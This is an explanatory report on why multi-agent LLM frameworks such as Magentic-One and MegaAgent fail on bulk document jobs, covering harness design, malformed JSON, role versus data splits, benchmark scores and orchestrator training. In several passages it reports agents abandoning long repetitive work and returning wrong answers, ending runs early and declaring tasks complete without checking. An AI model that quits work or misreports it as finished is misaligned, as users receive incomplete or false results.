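# Why multi-agent LLM frameworks fail on large tasks

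## How a multi-agent run works and what makes a task large

A multi-agent framework is software that runs several language models on one job and passes messages, files and results between them. Examples include MetaGPT, MegaAgent, and Microsoft's Magentic-One and AutoGen. Their designers mostly had in mind jobs where a modest number of models confer or take turns, such as answering a question that needs a few web searches and a short calculation. On jobs with thousands of documents, the frameworks often crash, stop with much of the work undone, or return an incorrect table.

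In *APWA*, Rose, Laws and colleagues (2026) use one such job to test a system of the same name, which they built for large workloads. The input is 4,096 free-text records from areas such as education, health and psychology. The system has to find and blank out 27 kinds of personal data, then return everything as one table with a row for each record. Any office worker could do a single record in a minute or two, so the difficulty comes from the number of records.

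### Models, agents and the program around them

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop, with instructions, a conversation history and tools it can call, such as a file reader or a web browser. The harness, an ordinary program around the agents, provides the loop and the tools. It calls the models, reads their output, runs the tools and stores the results. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. A framework is a reusable harness for several agents.

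Writers differ on how much a harness should check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves all reasoning to the model and has the harness accept whatever the model outputs. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) says ordinary code should compare an agent's claims with what is on the disk. Either approach may work for a chat assistant, because a person reads every reply. Nobody will read 4,096 rows, so a large run can hardly do without the checks.

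The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and decides when the run is finished. A worker is an agent that carries out one assigned part.

### From request to finished table

The run begins with a file and a request in plain language. The harness, which is ordinary code, stores the file and passes the request to the orchestrator. Most of the records stay in storage because the orchestrator doesn't have room for them. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of how the company's coding agent works, notes that the window has to hold both input and output, and that an agent making hundreds of tool calls may use it up. In APWA, the orchestrator therefore works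 from a compact description of the data, such as the column names and the row count, and can request a preview of a few rows.

A model does the planning. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an orchestrator that first writes down the facts it has, the facts to look up or work out, and some educated guesses. It then drafts a list of steps and assigns each one to an agent. This plan is only a hint and is not enforced. In Rose and colleagues' system, the orchestrator is called the manager, and its plan also has a field for how to partition the data. The manager can also write an output contract, which lists the tables that must exist at the end, with their columns and number of rows. For the redaction job, the contract would require one table of 4,096 rows.

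The two designs assign work differently. In Magentic-One, the orchestrator model answers five questions before each agent acts: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent goes next, and what that agent should do. A counter goes up whenever the answers indicate a loop or a lack of progress. Once it passes two, the orchestrator revises the plan and every agent starts again with an empty history. In APWA, the manager model can write a single template, roughly "redact the personal data in this row", and the harness fills it in once per row, making 4,096 assignments from one instruction.

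Each worker then reads its record and writes the redacted version. This step needs a language model because "Jordan" may be a person in one record and a country in the next, and the only way to tell is from the sentence. Ordinary code sends the text, waits for the reply and saves it. For redaction, one model call per record may be enough, and APWA has a lightweight mode for such cases, in which the worker has no tools. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call as the limiting case of an agent, so "worker" still fits. Magentic-One uses "agent" more broadly, counting its ComputerTerminal among its five agents even though it contains no model and only runs the code and commands it receives. The full log of messages, tool calls and outputs from a run is its trace.

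A worker's reply arrives as text, and the program that has to put it in a table must find where each field starts and ends. Hence structured output, meaning model output in a fixed machine-readable format. The usual format is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), which marks up data with braces, brackets, colons, commas and quotation marks. A redacted record might look like this:

```
{"id": 2071,
 "text": "Please call NAME on PHONE.",
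 "found": 2}
```

A schema formally describes the fields and types that such an output must have, and JSON Schema (2022) is a common language for writing one. The schema for this record would require whole numbers called "id" and "found" and a string called "text". Output is valid if it parses and conforms to its schema, even if its content is wrong, so a record that still contains the phone number can be valid.

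Now take away one quotation mark, the one after "PHONE.":

```
{"id": 2071,
 "text": "Please call NAME on PHONE.,
 "found": 2}
```

The parser, the code that turns JSON text into data, reads from left to right. It starts a string at the quotation mark before "Please" and ends it at the next quotation mark. With the closing mark missing, the string runs to the end of the line, and the parser stops there because a JSON string may not contain a raw line break. A parser that allowed the line break would get only a little further. It would end the string at the quotation mark before "found" and then fail on the bare word that follows, because JSON requires a comma or a closing brace there.

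One missing character in record 2,071 also loses the other 4,095 records, unless the harness has code for the case. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard, defines a JSON text as one value. The file of 4,096 records is therefore one value, a single array that closes some 12,000 lines after it opens. The parser can find the end of record 2,071 only by following quotation marks and braces, which no longer match. *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, from TC39, the committee that maintains JavaScript, adds that a conforming program should not accept text that breaks the grammar. Python's standard parser reports the line and column of the error and returns no data. Bray's standard lets parsers accept non-standard forms, which leaves room for repair, but no parser has to offer it.

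Either a model or code can do the merging. Code can quickly match redacted records to the originals by their "id". A model could instead read all the replies in its context window and generate every token of the table again, but it could drop any of the 4,096 rows. APWA combines the two approaches. The manager chooses an operation, such as joining two tables on a column, and code performs it.

The final step is deciding when to stop. In Magentic-One, a model decides whether the request is satisfied, and configurable limits on time and attempts can end the run if it never says yes. The orchestrator then reviews the transcript and reports a final answer or its best guess. APWA's manager can also declare the job done, but code compares the existing tables with the output contract and returns control to the manager if something is missing. This check can catch a table with 4,000 rows instead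 of 4,096, but not a phone number left in row 12. The manager also writes the contract, so if it misread the request at the start, the check will compare the tables with the wrong requirements.

### Four ways for a task to be large

A task can be large in several ways that call for different remedies. The simplest is having an input too long for the context window. If each record were 200 tokens long, all 4,096 records would total about 820,000 tokens, which would just fit in the one-million-token window that Rose and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 mini, one of the models they used.

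A task can exceed the context window even when its input fits, because the window must also hold the output. A redacted record is about as long as the original, so a model redacting the whole record in one pass would need about 1.6 million tokens. Many tasks are large only in input or only in output; a question about a huge archive, for example, may have a one-word answer.

Having too many items causes separate problems, even when every item is tiny. Rose and colleagues estimate that a model takes on the order of seconds to write the instruction for one part of a job. At two seconds each, 4,096 separate instructions take more than two hours to write. Even a bare list of identifiers can overload a model once it runs to thousands or millions of entries, whereas conventional data-processing software can normally assume that such a list fits in memory. Rare errors also become likely, since a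 worker call that goes wrong once in a thousand times will go wrong about four times in 4,096 calls.

Other tasks have too many dependent steps. Redaction has almost none, since no record has to wait for another. Summarising a long history by chapter, then by volume, then as a whole has several, because a volume can't be summarised until its chapters have been. Extra workers help within a level but don't shorten the wait between levels. Mistakes also carry over into later steps. If each of twenty steps is correct 95% of the time and nothing catches the errors, the whole chain is correct about 36% of the time. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a similar distinction in a 2025 description of its own research system. It said that multiple agents are well suited to heavily parallel work and information that exceeds one context window, but poorly suited to work with many dependencies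 between agents.

### Three kinds of parallel work

The redaction job is what Rose and colleagues call data-parallel, meaning that workers apply similar instructions to different portions of the data. In task-parallel work, workers apply different instructions to the same input. For example, one worker might search a contract for deadlines while another lists the payments due under it.

In replication-parallel work, all agents get nearly the same instructions and input, and the goal is to search a large space of solutions faster. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that runs several different plans for the same question at once, because some plans take much longer than others. According to the paper, it copies the whole job because systems like Magentic-One plan as they go, which leaves little to run in parallel within a single plan.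 A job with 4,096 known records doesn't have this problem, because all its parts are there from the start.

*A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Xu, Tian and Jiang, 2026) makes a coarser division between running several complete attempts and running parts of one attempt at the same time. The second level includes both data-parallel and task-parallel work. The two levels are easy to combine. For example, a cautious builder could split the records among workers and still have three workers redact each record independently.

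### What goes wrong, and how the run ends

Three failures recur in large jobs, and Rose and colleagues met all of them when they gave this kind of document work to two existing frameworks. First, coordination breaks down, for example when the orchestrator sends a request to the wrong agent or declares the job finished while a worker is still busy. Second, malformed JSON crashes the harness. Third, the work is divided the wrong way. A role split divides a task by kind of work, such as among a planner, a writer and a reviewer, while a data split gives every worker the same instructions and a different portion of the input. Under a role split of the redaction job, a single writer still has to process all 4,096 records.

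The person waiting for the table sees only how the run ended, not these causes. In a crash, the harness hits an error it cannot handle and the run produces no final answer. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent methods, separates these cases from wrong answers in its error analysis, because a system that failed to deliver an answer due to a formatting error may have reasoned well until then.

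A run that stops early looks healthier, because the program exits normally and may produce a table, but the table might have 1,500 rows instead of 4,096. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists premature termination as a separate failure, next to the opposite fault of not recognising that the work is complete. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* describes a typical case, in which agents were looking up the coordinates of a series of birthplaces, noticed how long and repetitive the search was, gave up and returned a wrong answer. Redacting 4,096 records is also very repetitive, so agents may abandon it for the same reason.

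A run that finishes with wrong content is the hardest failure to notice. The table has all 4,096 rows and the right type in every field, but some phone numbers are still in the text. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often complete without any hard error signal. A row count is enough to detect a run that stopped early, but finding the leftover phone numbers requires comparing the table with correct answers, or at least with the original records.

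The same cause can lead to any of these endings. Malformed JSON from one worker crashes a harness that can't handle it. If the harness skips whatever it can't parse, the run continues, but the table is missing a few rows. If it repairs the text by guesswork, the table may have every row but a wrong value in one.

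## How two frameworks failed on large document jobs

Rose and colleagues gave the same document jobs to Magentic-One, MegaAgent, their own system APWA, and a single model call with all the data in the prompt. Magentic-One and MegaAgent returned nothing in most runs, and what they did return was mostly wrong. Both also failed on jobs that the single call handled easily, so input size can't fully explain their failures.

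### Magentic-One: one agent acts at a time

Magentic-One has a fixed team of five agents. The Orchestrator directs the other four. The WebSurfer operates a web browser, the FileSurfer opens documents in a read-only viewer, the Coder writes Python programs, and the ComputerTerminal runs them. Fourney and colleagues deliberately divided the team by tool. They argue that in a team modelled on human jobs, a researcher and a data analyst might both need a browser, whereas one WebSurfer can serve any task. They left an experimental comparison of the two designs to future work.

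The Orchestrator records its facts, guesses and plan in a task ledger. Before each step, it records its answers to the five questions in a progress ledger. The ledgers seem to help. When Fourney and colleagues tried a simpler orchestrator that only chose the next speaker, performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and calculation.

Every step goes through the Orchestrator, so only one agent works at a time. This is tolerable for a question that takes a few dozen steps, although Fourney and colleagues estimate that a task may already cost several dollars and take tens of minutes. At ten seconds per record, handling 4,096 records this way would take more than eleven hours.

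The team could avoid the wait by writing a program that loops over the records and has a language model read each one. But in the 2024 version, the Coder and the ComputerTerminal could not run code that needs an API key, the credential a program uses to call a commercial model. They could only use programs that look for patterns, such as strings of digits shaped like phone numbers. The Coder also wrote a new standalone program for every request, and these programs sometimes failed because they relied on functions from an earlier program that were no longer available.

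Magentic-One did well on the kind of work its designers had in mind. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, it solved 38% of GAIA's test questions, a result statistically comparable to those of the best systems of October 2024. However, GAIA answers are short strings that a program can check by simple matching. Fourney and colleagues also noticed that Magentic-One compared better with its rivals on hard questions than on easy ones. They suspected that it has a fixed overhead, which helps on long tasks but adds chances for error on short ones.

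### MegaAgent: a boss agent that recruits teams

*MegaAgent* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) describes a framework for running many agents at once. The user gives one prompt to a boss agent, which splits the task and creates an admin agent for each part. If a part is too much for its admin, the admin recruits more agents, which can also recruit and become admins. Groups at the same level work in parallel. Ordinary agents exchange messages only within their group, while admins can also write to each other.

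Each agent has a message queue. An agent is idle and makes no model calls while its queue is empty. Otherwise, it takes all waiting messages as one batch, calls the model and sends out the results. The agents share files under version control. Before an agent changes a file, it submits the identifier of the version it read. The file system then merges the change into the latest version and returns any conflict with another agent's edits to the agent to resolve.

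Wang and colleagues also built in three layers of checking. Every agent keeps a checklist, every admin reviews its group, and the boss reviews the output of all the groups at the end. An admin checks the format first. If a Python file won't run, for example, the admin logs the error and asks for another attempt. It then compares the content with the assignment. The reviewers are all language models too. Wang and colleagues concede that output formats still sometimes deviate from the task's requirements, and that errors can spread because models write the checklists.

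Their largest demonstration was a policy simulation on GPT-4o mini. A "national leader" agent recruited ministers, the ministers recruited more agents, and about 590 agents produced policies for an imaginary country in 2,991 seconds. The run used 8.8 million tokens, of which fewer than 400,000 were output. Wang and colleagues attributed the imbalance largely to conversation between agents. When they turned off parallel work, they stopped the run after four hours with the policies still incomplete.

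The simulation shows that MegaAgent can start hundreds of agents and keep them busy, but it is much weaker evidence about accuracy over thousands of items. Five language models judged whether each of 31 policies was reasonable, and on average they approved 27.4. A policy missing a paragraph could still pass this test, so the result doesn't show whether MegaAgent can fill in a large table without dropping rows. The paper's other coordination test, writing a playable board game, used only seven agents.

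### The jobs, the models and the scores

The redaction job came in sizes of 64, 512 and 4,096 records. For a summarising job, Rose and colleagues used three works from Project Gutenberg. *Romeo and Juliet* is 166 kB long and has 26 scenes in five acts. Hardy's *The Dynasts* is 942 kB long and has 130 scenes in 19 acts and three parts. Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* is 10.5 MB long and has four levels, with 2,588 passages at the lowest. The system had to summarise every unit, from the lowest level up to the whole work, using the summaries from each level to write those for the next.

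In the extraction job, the system had to pull data from documents in formats such as LaTeX, XML, CSV and HTML and return it as JSON that followed a given schema. Of the four document collections, only the smallest, on chemistry, fit into the context window of GPT-5.4 mini.

The plain call, Magentic-One and APWA used GPT-5.4 mini in the main comparison. MegaAgent used an older model, GPT-4.1 mini. For the plain call, Rose and colleagues also turned on structured generation, where the software running the model makes its output follow a schema.

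They measured three things. The failure rate is the share of runs that ended without any usable output, and "usable" sets a low bar here, since a file that scored zero on everything still counted as output. The structural score measures form: for redaction, whether the table has the right columns and the right number of rows. The semantic score measures content. For redaction it is an F1 score, calculated for each of the 27 kinds of personal data and then averaged:

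F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of items a system marked as personal data that really were personal data. Recall (R) is the share of the real personal data that the system found. For summaries, the semantic score is ROUGE-1, an F1 score based on the single words a summary shares with a reference summary. Both scores leave out failed runs.

Each cell below gives the failure rate, followed by the structural and semantic scores where there was any output to score.

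| Job | Plain call | Magentic-One | MegaAgent | APWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Romeo and Juliet*, 166 kB | 0%; 1.00, 0.43 | 100% | 80%; 0.14, 0.04 | 0%; 0.95, 0.42 |
| *The Dynasts*, 942 kB | 60%; 0.98, 0.21 | 100% | 80%; 0.21, 0.02 | 0%; 0.95, 0.42 |
| *Decline and Fall*, 10.5 MB | 100% | 100% | 70%; 0.16, 0.02 | 0%; 0.92, 0.23 |
| 64 records | 0%; 1.00, 0.78 | 100% | 60%; 0.38, 0.00 | 0%; 1.00, 0.76 |
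| 512 records | 0%; 0.75, 0.16 | 100% | 80%; 0.00, 0.00 | 0%; 1.00, 0.77 |
| 4,096 records | 100% | 80%; 1.00, 0.18 | 70%; 0.25, 0.00 | 0%; 0.90, 0.54 |

### Where each system broke down

On the smallest jobs the plain call was as good as APWA, and it summarised *Romeo and Juliet* in 19 seconds where APWA took 157. But the plain call began to fail well before the input outgrew the context window. On *The Dynasts*, 60% of the calls returned nothing, although the text is about 240,000 tokens long (at the usual estimate of four characters per token), a quarter of the window. With 512 records, every call returned a table, but the semantic score dropped from 0.78 to 0.16. Rose and colleagues count this job as solved, which is generous. These calls took 41 seconds on average, compared with 37 seconds for 64 records, so the model probably stopped long before it had rewritten all 512.

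Rose and colleagues write that failure rates rose with the number of documents for every rival system, but their figures show this only for the plain call. Magentic-One failed every time on 64 records, and the largest redaction job was the only one on which it returned anything. MegaAgent's failure rate moved between 60% and 80% with no clear trend. Whatever stopped the two frameworks on 64 records was present before size became a problem, so a builder who tries one of them on a small sample may well see it fail.

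Magentic-One took 91 seconds on the 4,096 records, and its output had a perfect structural score but a semantic score of 0.18. Its agents act one at a time, so they can't have read all the records in that time when APWA needed 221 seconds with many workers in parallel. A pattern-matching program could have processed them that quickly, and Rose and colleagues report that Magentic-One generally used code for the jobs instead of having a model read the text. The resulting table would pass a check on its columns and row count, but most of the redaction is wrong.

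The results on extraction were similar. MegaAgent produced output in six of 20 runs, always with a semantic score of zero. When Magentic-One produced output, its average semantic score ranged from 0.05 to 0.46 depending on the collection. APWA, using the same model, scored between 0.53 and 0.86 and failed 10% of the time on each collection.

APWA also struggled with the largest job, despite a reported failure rate of 0%. Its semantic score averaged 0.77 on 512 records, with a standard deviation of 0.04, but only 0.54 on 4,096 records, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The wide spread suggests that some runs collapsed while others went normally. Precision, recall and the share of records redacted exactly right all fell to about 70% of their values at 512 records. All these figures, including the average and spread of the semantic score, would fit ten runs in which seven went as well as before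 and three scored zero. The paper doesn't state the number of runs, so this split is an inference. If it is right, a user with 4,096 records had roughly a three in ten chance of getting nothing correctly redacted.

The summaries of Gibbon also scored poorly, at 0.23. Using the full GPT-5.4 as manager, while keeping GPT-5.4 mini for the workers, raised the score to 0.37 and the cost of a run from $5.24 to $6.57. Better planning evidently helped, but the summaries still shared fairly few words with the references.

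### What happened inside the failed runs

Rose and colleagues describe two kinds of failure in Magentic-One. In the first, the Orchestrator confused the Coder with the ComputerTerminal and sent requests to the wrong one, so neither did any useful work. The Coder can only write programs and the ComputerTerminal can only run them, so even a trivial script requires a correctly addressed instruction to each. Presumably the ComputerTerminal had nothing to execute when it received a request in English, and the Coder could only produce more code when asked for results. This problem doesn't depend on the number of records, which may be why Magentic-One failed with only 64.

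The other kind of failure does depend on size. On the Gibbon corpus, the FileSurfer agent tried to page through the whole list of more than 2,500 documents. It consumed over 6.5 million input tokens and blocked all progress until the run hit its 30-minute limit. The entire corpus is about 2.6 million tokens long by the same estimate as before, so the agent used more than twice as many tokens as it would take to read everything once.

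A likely reason is that a model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the conversation each time. If every page adds *t* tokens to the history, reading *n* pages uses *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens. At 1,000 tokens per page, the total passes 6.5 million at page 114. Meanwhile the other agents had to wait, because only one acts at a time. The Orchestrator's counter for loops and stalls should in principle catch such cases, but opening one new document after another can easily look like progress.

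MegaAgent failed differently. In one summarising run, its lead agent split the work by role among three new agents, one for each level of the text, named "SceneSummarizer", "ActSummarizer" and "FullSummarizer". The SceneSummarizer had to summarise every scene, 26 or 130 depending on the play, while the other two had little to work with until it finished. It was slow, and the lead agent ended the task before the scene summaries were done. MegaAgent had managed 590 agents in the policy simulation, but here it gave one agent most of the reading. Rose and colleagues also blame its results on the extraction job on dividing the work purely by role.

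In other runs, MegaAgent's agents wrote large output files in malformed JSON, which crashed the harness, and the user lost any correct work the agents had done up to that point. The format reviews that Wang and colleagues describe did not prevent this. A language model reading a long file is less reliable than a parser at catching an error as small as a missing quotation mark.

Rose and colleagues don't say how often each of these incidents occurred. They describe the three summarisers in "one" run and the JSON crashes in "other runs", so malformed JSON may have caused most of MegaAgent's failures or only a couple. The incidents are good evidence that such failures happen in practice, and they show how they happen. To decide which failure to fix first, builders will have to look at the traces of their own runs.

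Another experiment in the paper suggests that coordination is Magentic-One's weak spot. Rose and colleagues let APWA use Magentic-One's WebSurfer agent as a worker and asked for short reports on 10, 20 and 100 topics. The 100-topic run took about ten minutes, and a language model acting as judge rated 99 of the reports both relevant and factual. WebSurfer therefore did well when a different harness assigned the topics. This is only loose evidence, because WebSurfer played no part in the failures the paper describes, and Rose and colleagues did not give the same job to the full Magentic-One team.

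### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers who ran this comparison also built APWA, the winning system. They chose jobs that split neatly into parallel parts, and their instructions to APWA's manager include examples of how to split work this way. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether APWA can handle other patterns. Magentic-One's designers built it for open-ended questions. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how these frameworks handle bulk document jobs without adaptation, but it is a poor guide to how well they could perform if a skilled builder adapted them.

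MegaAgent ran on an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, which may explain part of the gap. A newer model might produce malformed JSON less often, for example. The paper is inconsistent about which model MegaAgent used, because its description of the set-up has the rival systems running on the same models as APWA. Rerunning MegaAgent on the newer GPT-5.4 mini would show how much the model matters. The model is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Magentic-One used GPT-5.4 mini and failed even more often.

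The twenty extraction runs covered four collections, so each collection had only five. A system that succeeds 45% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all five, so differences such as 60% against 80% in the table mean very little. The overall result is more reliable. If the other jobs also had five runs each, Magentic-One produced one output in 30 attempts at summarising and redaction, which bad luck doesn't explain.

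MegaAgent's failure rates on the three summarising jobs are 80%, 80% and 70% in the main table but 60%, 60% and 40% in the appendix. The running times are identical in both places, so both sets of rates probably come from the same outputs. Two, two and three outputs would give the first set if there were ten runs per job, and the second if there were five. The appendix refers to "selected trials" without explaining how they were selected. Depending on which set is right, MegaAgent returned something for the Gibbon job either 30% or 60% of the time, although the quality was dismal either way.

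The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. According to the text, Magentic-One produced output in four of the 20 extraction runs, but the failure rates in the appendix imply five. The text also reports output from only one Magentic-One run on the 4,096 records, yet the appendix gives a spread for that score, which requires at least two runs. APWA's running times on the summarising jobs are 157, 210 and 329 seconds in the main table, but 94, 134 and 235 seconds in a later table that should describe the same combination of models. None of this changes the ranking, but the percentages can't be relied on as precise figures.

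No other group appears to have repeated the experiment, and the developers of the two frameworks don't seem to have replied to it. The nearest independent evidence is *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing a failed run to the agent and step responsible. It includes runs of Magentic-One. Across the systems it covers, orchestrators and planners were responsible for 18% to 29% of failures, and agents that act on the outside world, for example by browsing the web or editing code, for about half.

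Fourney and colleagues had earlier used GPT-4o to label faults in Magentic-One's logs. The most common fault was repeating an action that wasn't working, such as a fruitless search, and the second most common was declaring a task complete without checking the result. The half-hour the FileSurfer spent among Gibbon's passages would count as a failure of an agent that acts on the outside world. So misrouting by the Orchestrator, which is prominent in Rose and colleagues' account, probably makes up a smaller share of Magentic-One's failures in general than of its failures on these document jobs.

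## Splitting the work by role or by data

A run can go wrong even when every message reaches the right agent, because the orchestrator divided the work badly at the start. In the MegaAgent run with three summarisers, one agent got nearly all the reading. A builder can estimate the effect of such a division before the run using little more than the number of items at each stage.

### Why a role split leaves a large job large

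Gibbon's *Decline and Fall*, the largest summarising job that Rose and colleagues set, has 2,588 passages, 296 parts, 71 chapters and 6 volumes. Summarising each of these, and then the whole work, requires 2,962 summaries. Assume a model needs 10 seconds for each, whatever the level.

Suppose the orchestrator creates one agent per level. The passage agent works for about 7.2 hours, and the other four need about an hour in total. If those four wait for it to finish, the job takes 8.2 hours, as long as one agent working alone. If they start on each part as soon as its passages are ready, the job still takes just over 7.2 hours.

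If 100 workers split the work at each level, each with the same instruction but different text, they finish the passages in 26 waves and the whole job in 32, or about 5.3 minutes.

| Level | Summaries | Time for one agent | Waves with 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 2,588 | 7.2 hours | 26 |
| Parts | 296 | 49 minutes | 3 |
| Chapters | 71 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| Volumes | 6 | 1 minute | 1 |
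| Whole work | 1 | 10 seconds | 1 |

With 1,000 workers the job takes seven waves, and with 2,588 it takes five, the minimum for five levels.

The same reasoning applies to any job in which every item goes through several kinds of work. If there are *n* items and role *i* needs *t*ᵢ seconds per item, a team with one agent per role needs at least *n* × max(*t*ᵢ) seconds, even if the agents' work overlaps perfectly. If *w* workers each do all the steps for their own items, they need about (*n*/*w*) × Σ*t*ᵢ seconds. For example, if 4,096 records each need 6 seconds of redacting, 3 of checking and 1 of formatting, three specialists need at least 6.8 hours, because redacting alone takes that long. Three generalists need 3.8 hours, and a hundred need 7 minutes. With one agent per role, the job can't use more than three specialists, because it has only three kinds of work.

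These figures leave out planning and merging, but APWA's timings follow a similar pattern. APWA took 52 to 66 seconds per level of summaries on all three works, although Gibbon has about 100 times as many lowest-level units as *Romeo and Juliet*. With enough workers, running time seems to depend much more on the number of rounds than on the number of items.

A role split can also multiply the reading. In a redaction team with 27 specialists, one for each kind of personal data, each specialist would have to read all 4,096 records, because any record might contain the kind of data it looks for. At 200 tokens per record, the team would read 22 million tokens instead of 820,000, and would still take as long as one agent reading the file alone.

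The obvious fix is to make many copies of the busiest role, but this splits the work by data, even though the copies share a role. For example, a hundred agents summarising different scenes would have worked well for MegaAgent.

### Why frameworks choose roles anyway

Some frameworks have roles built in. Wang and colleagues say that users of MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, must design roles such as product manager and software engineer in advance. Rose and colleagues place ChatDev, another framework for writing software, among the systems that copy human workflows with specialised teams. They also list CrewAI among the industry frameworks that follow earlier research designs based on roles, conversations or graphs.

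In MegaAgent, the boss agent invents the roles so that users don't have to write them by hand, but the prompts still steer it towards job titles. In the policy simulation, the prompt made the boss a national leader and told it, "You are now recruiting ministers and assigning work to them." For the board game, the prompt made it the head of a software development club. The framework itself also gives every admin agent a defined role.

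Splitting the work by role succeeded for the policies because each ministry had its own document to write, so the roles divided the output as well as the kinds of work. Something similar probably happened with the board game, where seven agents took 800 seconds working in parallel and 4,505 taking turns. That 5.6-fold speed-up is close to the maximum for seven agents, so their loads must have been fairly even, unlike those in the summarising run.

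Wang and colleagues argue that MegaAgent's communication cost grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. But a deep hierarchy doesn't speed up the work if one agent has to do most of the reading.

It is less clear why a model divides work by role when it could choose otherwise, and neither group tested this. The wording of the prompts is one likely cause. Another may be the training text, which is full of companies, ministries and project teams but has far fewer descriptions of a hundred people given identical instructions.

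Convenience may matter even more. An orchestrator can write three job descriptions in a few seconds without looking at the data. To split Gibbon by passage, it would first have to find out how many passages there are. Rose and colleagues point out that MegaAgent's admins must create each worker individually, and at two seconds per instruction, 2,588 instructions take almost an hour and a half. Without a quicker way to hand out work, creating a few specialized agents, such as a SceneSummarizer, is a reasonable choice.

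APWA does have a tool for doing this faster, and its manager split these jobs by data. But its prompt also includes examples of parallel work, so the comparison can't show whether the tool or the examples made the difference. It would be useful to test MegaAgent with only the tool and then with only the examples.

### Training an orchestrator to work in parallel

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, met a related problem when it trained an orchestrator. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its researchers describe "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on a single agent although it could create others. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which lets a model attempt many tasks and strengthens the behaviour that earned high rewards. The reward had three terms:

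r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The first term counters serial collapse by rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents, Moonshot's name for workers. By itself, it would also encourage the orchestrator to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, which the researchers call spurious parallelism. They therefore added r_finish, which rewards completed subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the final result is rewarded.

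Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps, a measure of how long a run takes when some of its work happens at the same time:

critical steps = Σ over stages (steps of the main agent + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the main agent takes one step to start ten subagents, and they run in parallel for 12 steps each, the run has 121 steps in total but only 13 critical steps. Counting critical steps makes a bad role split easy to see. At one step per summary, a single passage agent needs 2,588 critical steps to summarize Gibbon's passages, while 100 workers with equal shares need 26. The training prompts contained tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. They never included an instruction for the orchestrator to work in parallel.

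On WideSearch, a benchmark that asks for tables of facts from many web pages, using a swarm of agents instead of a single agent raised the F1 score for individual table entries from 72.7% to 79.0%. The swarm reached a given target score 3 to 4.5 times as fast, and the speedup was larger for higher targets. On Moonshot's own benchmark, which includes jobs with more than 100 input documents, the score rose from 41.6 to 58.3. These results compare a trained orchestrator and its subagents with one agent, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case it covers, but adds that outsiders can't fully reproduce its data and experiments.

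Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, make it possible to separate the two effects. They used a small model with 4 billion parameters, both as a lead agent and as the subagents it directs, and compared it with a single agent on WideSearch. These are the F1 scores for individual table entries:

| | Single agent | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
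| After training | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Adding subagents gained 11 or 12 points, and training gained 8 or 9, so a builder who can't train a model can get more than half of the combined improvement just by dividing the work. As the number of subagents rose, the untrained system improved at first but got worse at ten, while the trained system was still improving at ten. The researchers suspect that conflicting replies overwhelmed the untrained system's lead agent.

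Moonshot froze the subagents and trained only the orchestrator, because one can't tell from a wrong final answer which agent made the mistake. Xu, Xu and colleagues instead trained all the agents together and gave each the same reward, though they acknowledge that a shared reward doesn't distinguish poor planning from poor searching. They averaged the training signal over the agents in a run so that a lead agent couldn't gain influence by creating more agents. They also barred subagents from creating other subagents, because this had badly destabilised training.

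Neither system splits the work purely by data. Moonshot's orchestrator creates specialists to suit the task, and *AOrchestra* (2026) describes another trainable orchestrator that does this instead of choosing from fixed roles. This flexibility helps in open-ended research, where the subtasks aren't known in advance. It is mostly unnecessary for thousands of known records, and the systems are also too small to handle that many. The *WideSeek-R1* lead agent could start ten subagents in each of ten turns. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for the later K2.6, lists a maximum of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, which is too few steps for 4,096 records even at one step each.

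The scores are also far below what a complete table requires. After training, the *WideSeek-R1* system had an F1 score of 15.3% for whole rows, and only 0.4% of its tables were entirely correct. The model is small, but DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, also got 0.4% of tables entirely correct when working alone.

### Dividing by what each agent needs to know

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends dividing work by context, meaning the information an agent needs for its part. Two pieces of work that need the same information should stay with one agent, even if they are different kinds of work.

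The advice comes partly from an experiment with a software team of a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer. These agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic compares such teams to a game of telephone, because each handoff loses some information. A tester, for example, doesn't know why the implementer made a choice. Anthropic therefore suggests having the agent that writes a feature also write its tests.

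It treats a boundary as safe when the agents on either side rarely need to consult each other. One agent can study Asian markets while another studies European ones, and two agents can build two software components if the interface between them is already fixed. Giving the planning, writing and testing of one feature to separate agents would be a bad division, as would any other split that requires agents to keep updating each other.

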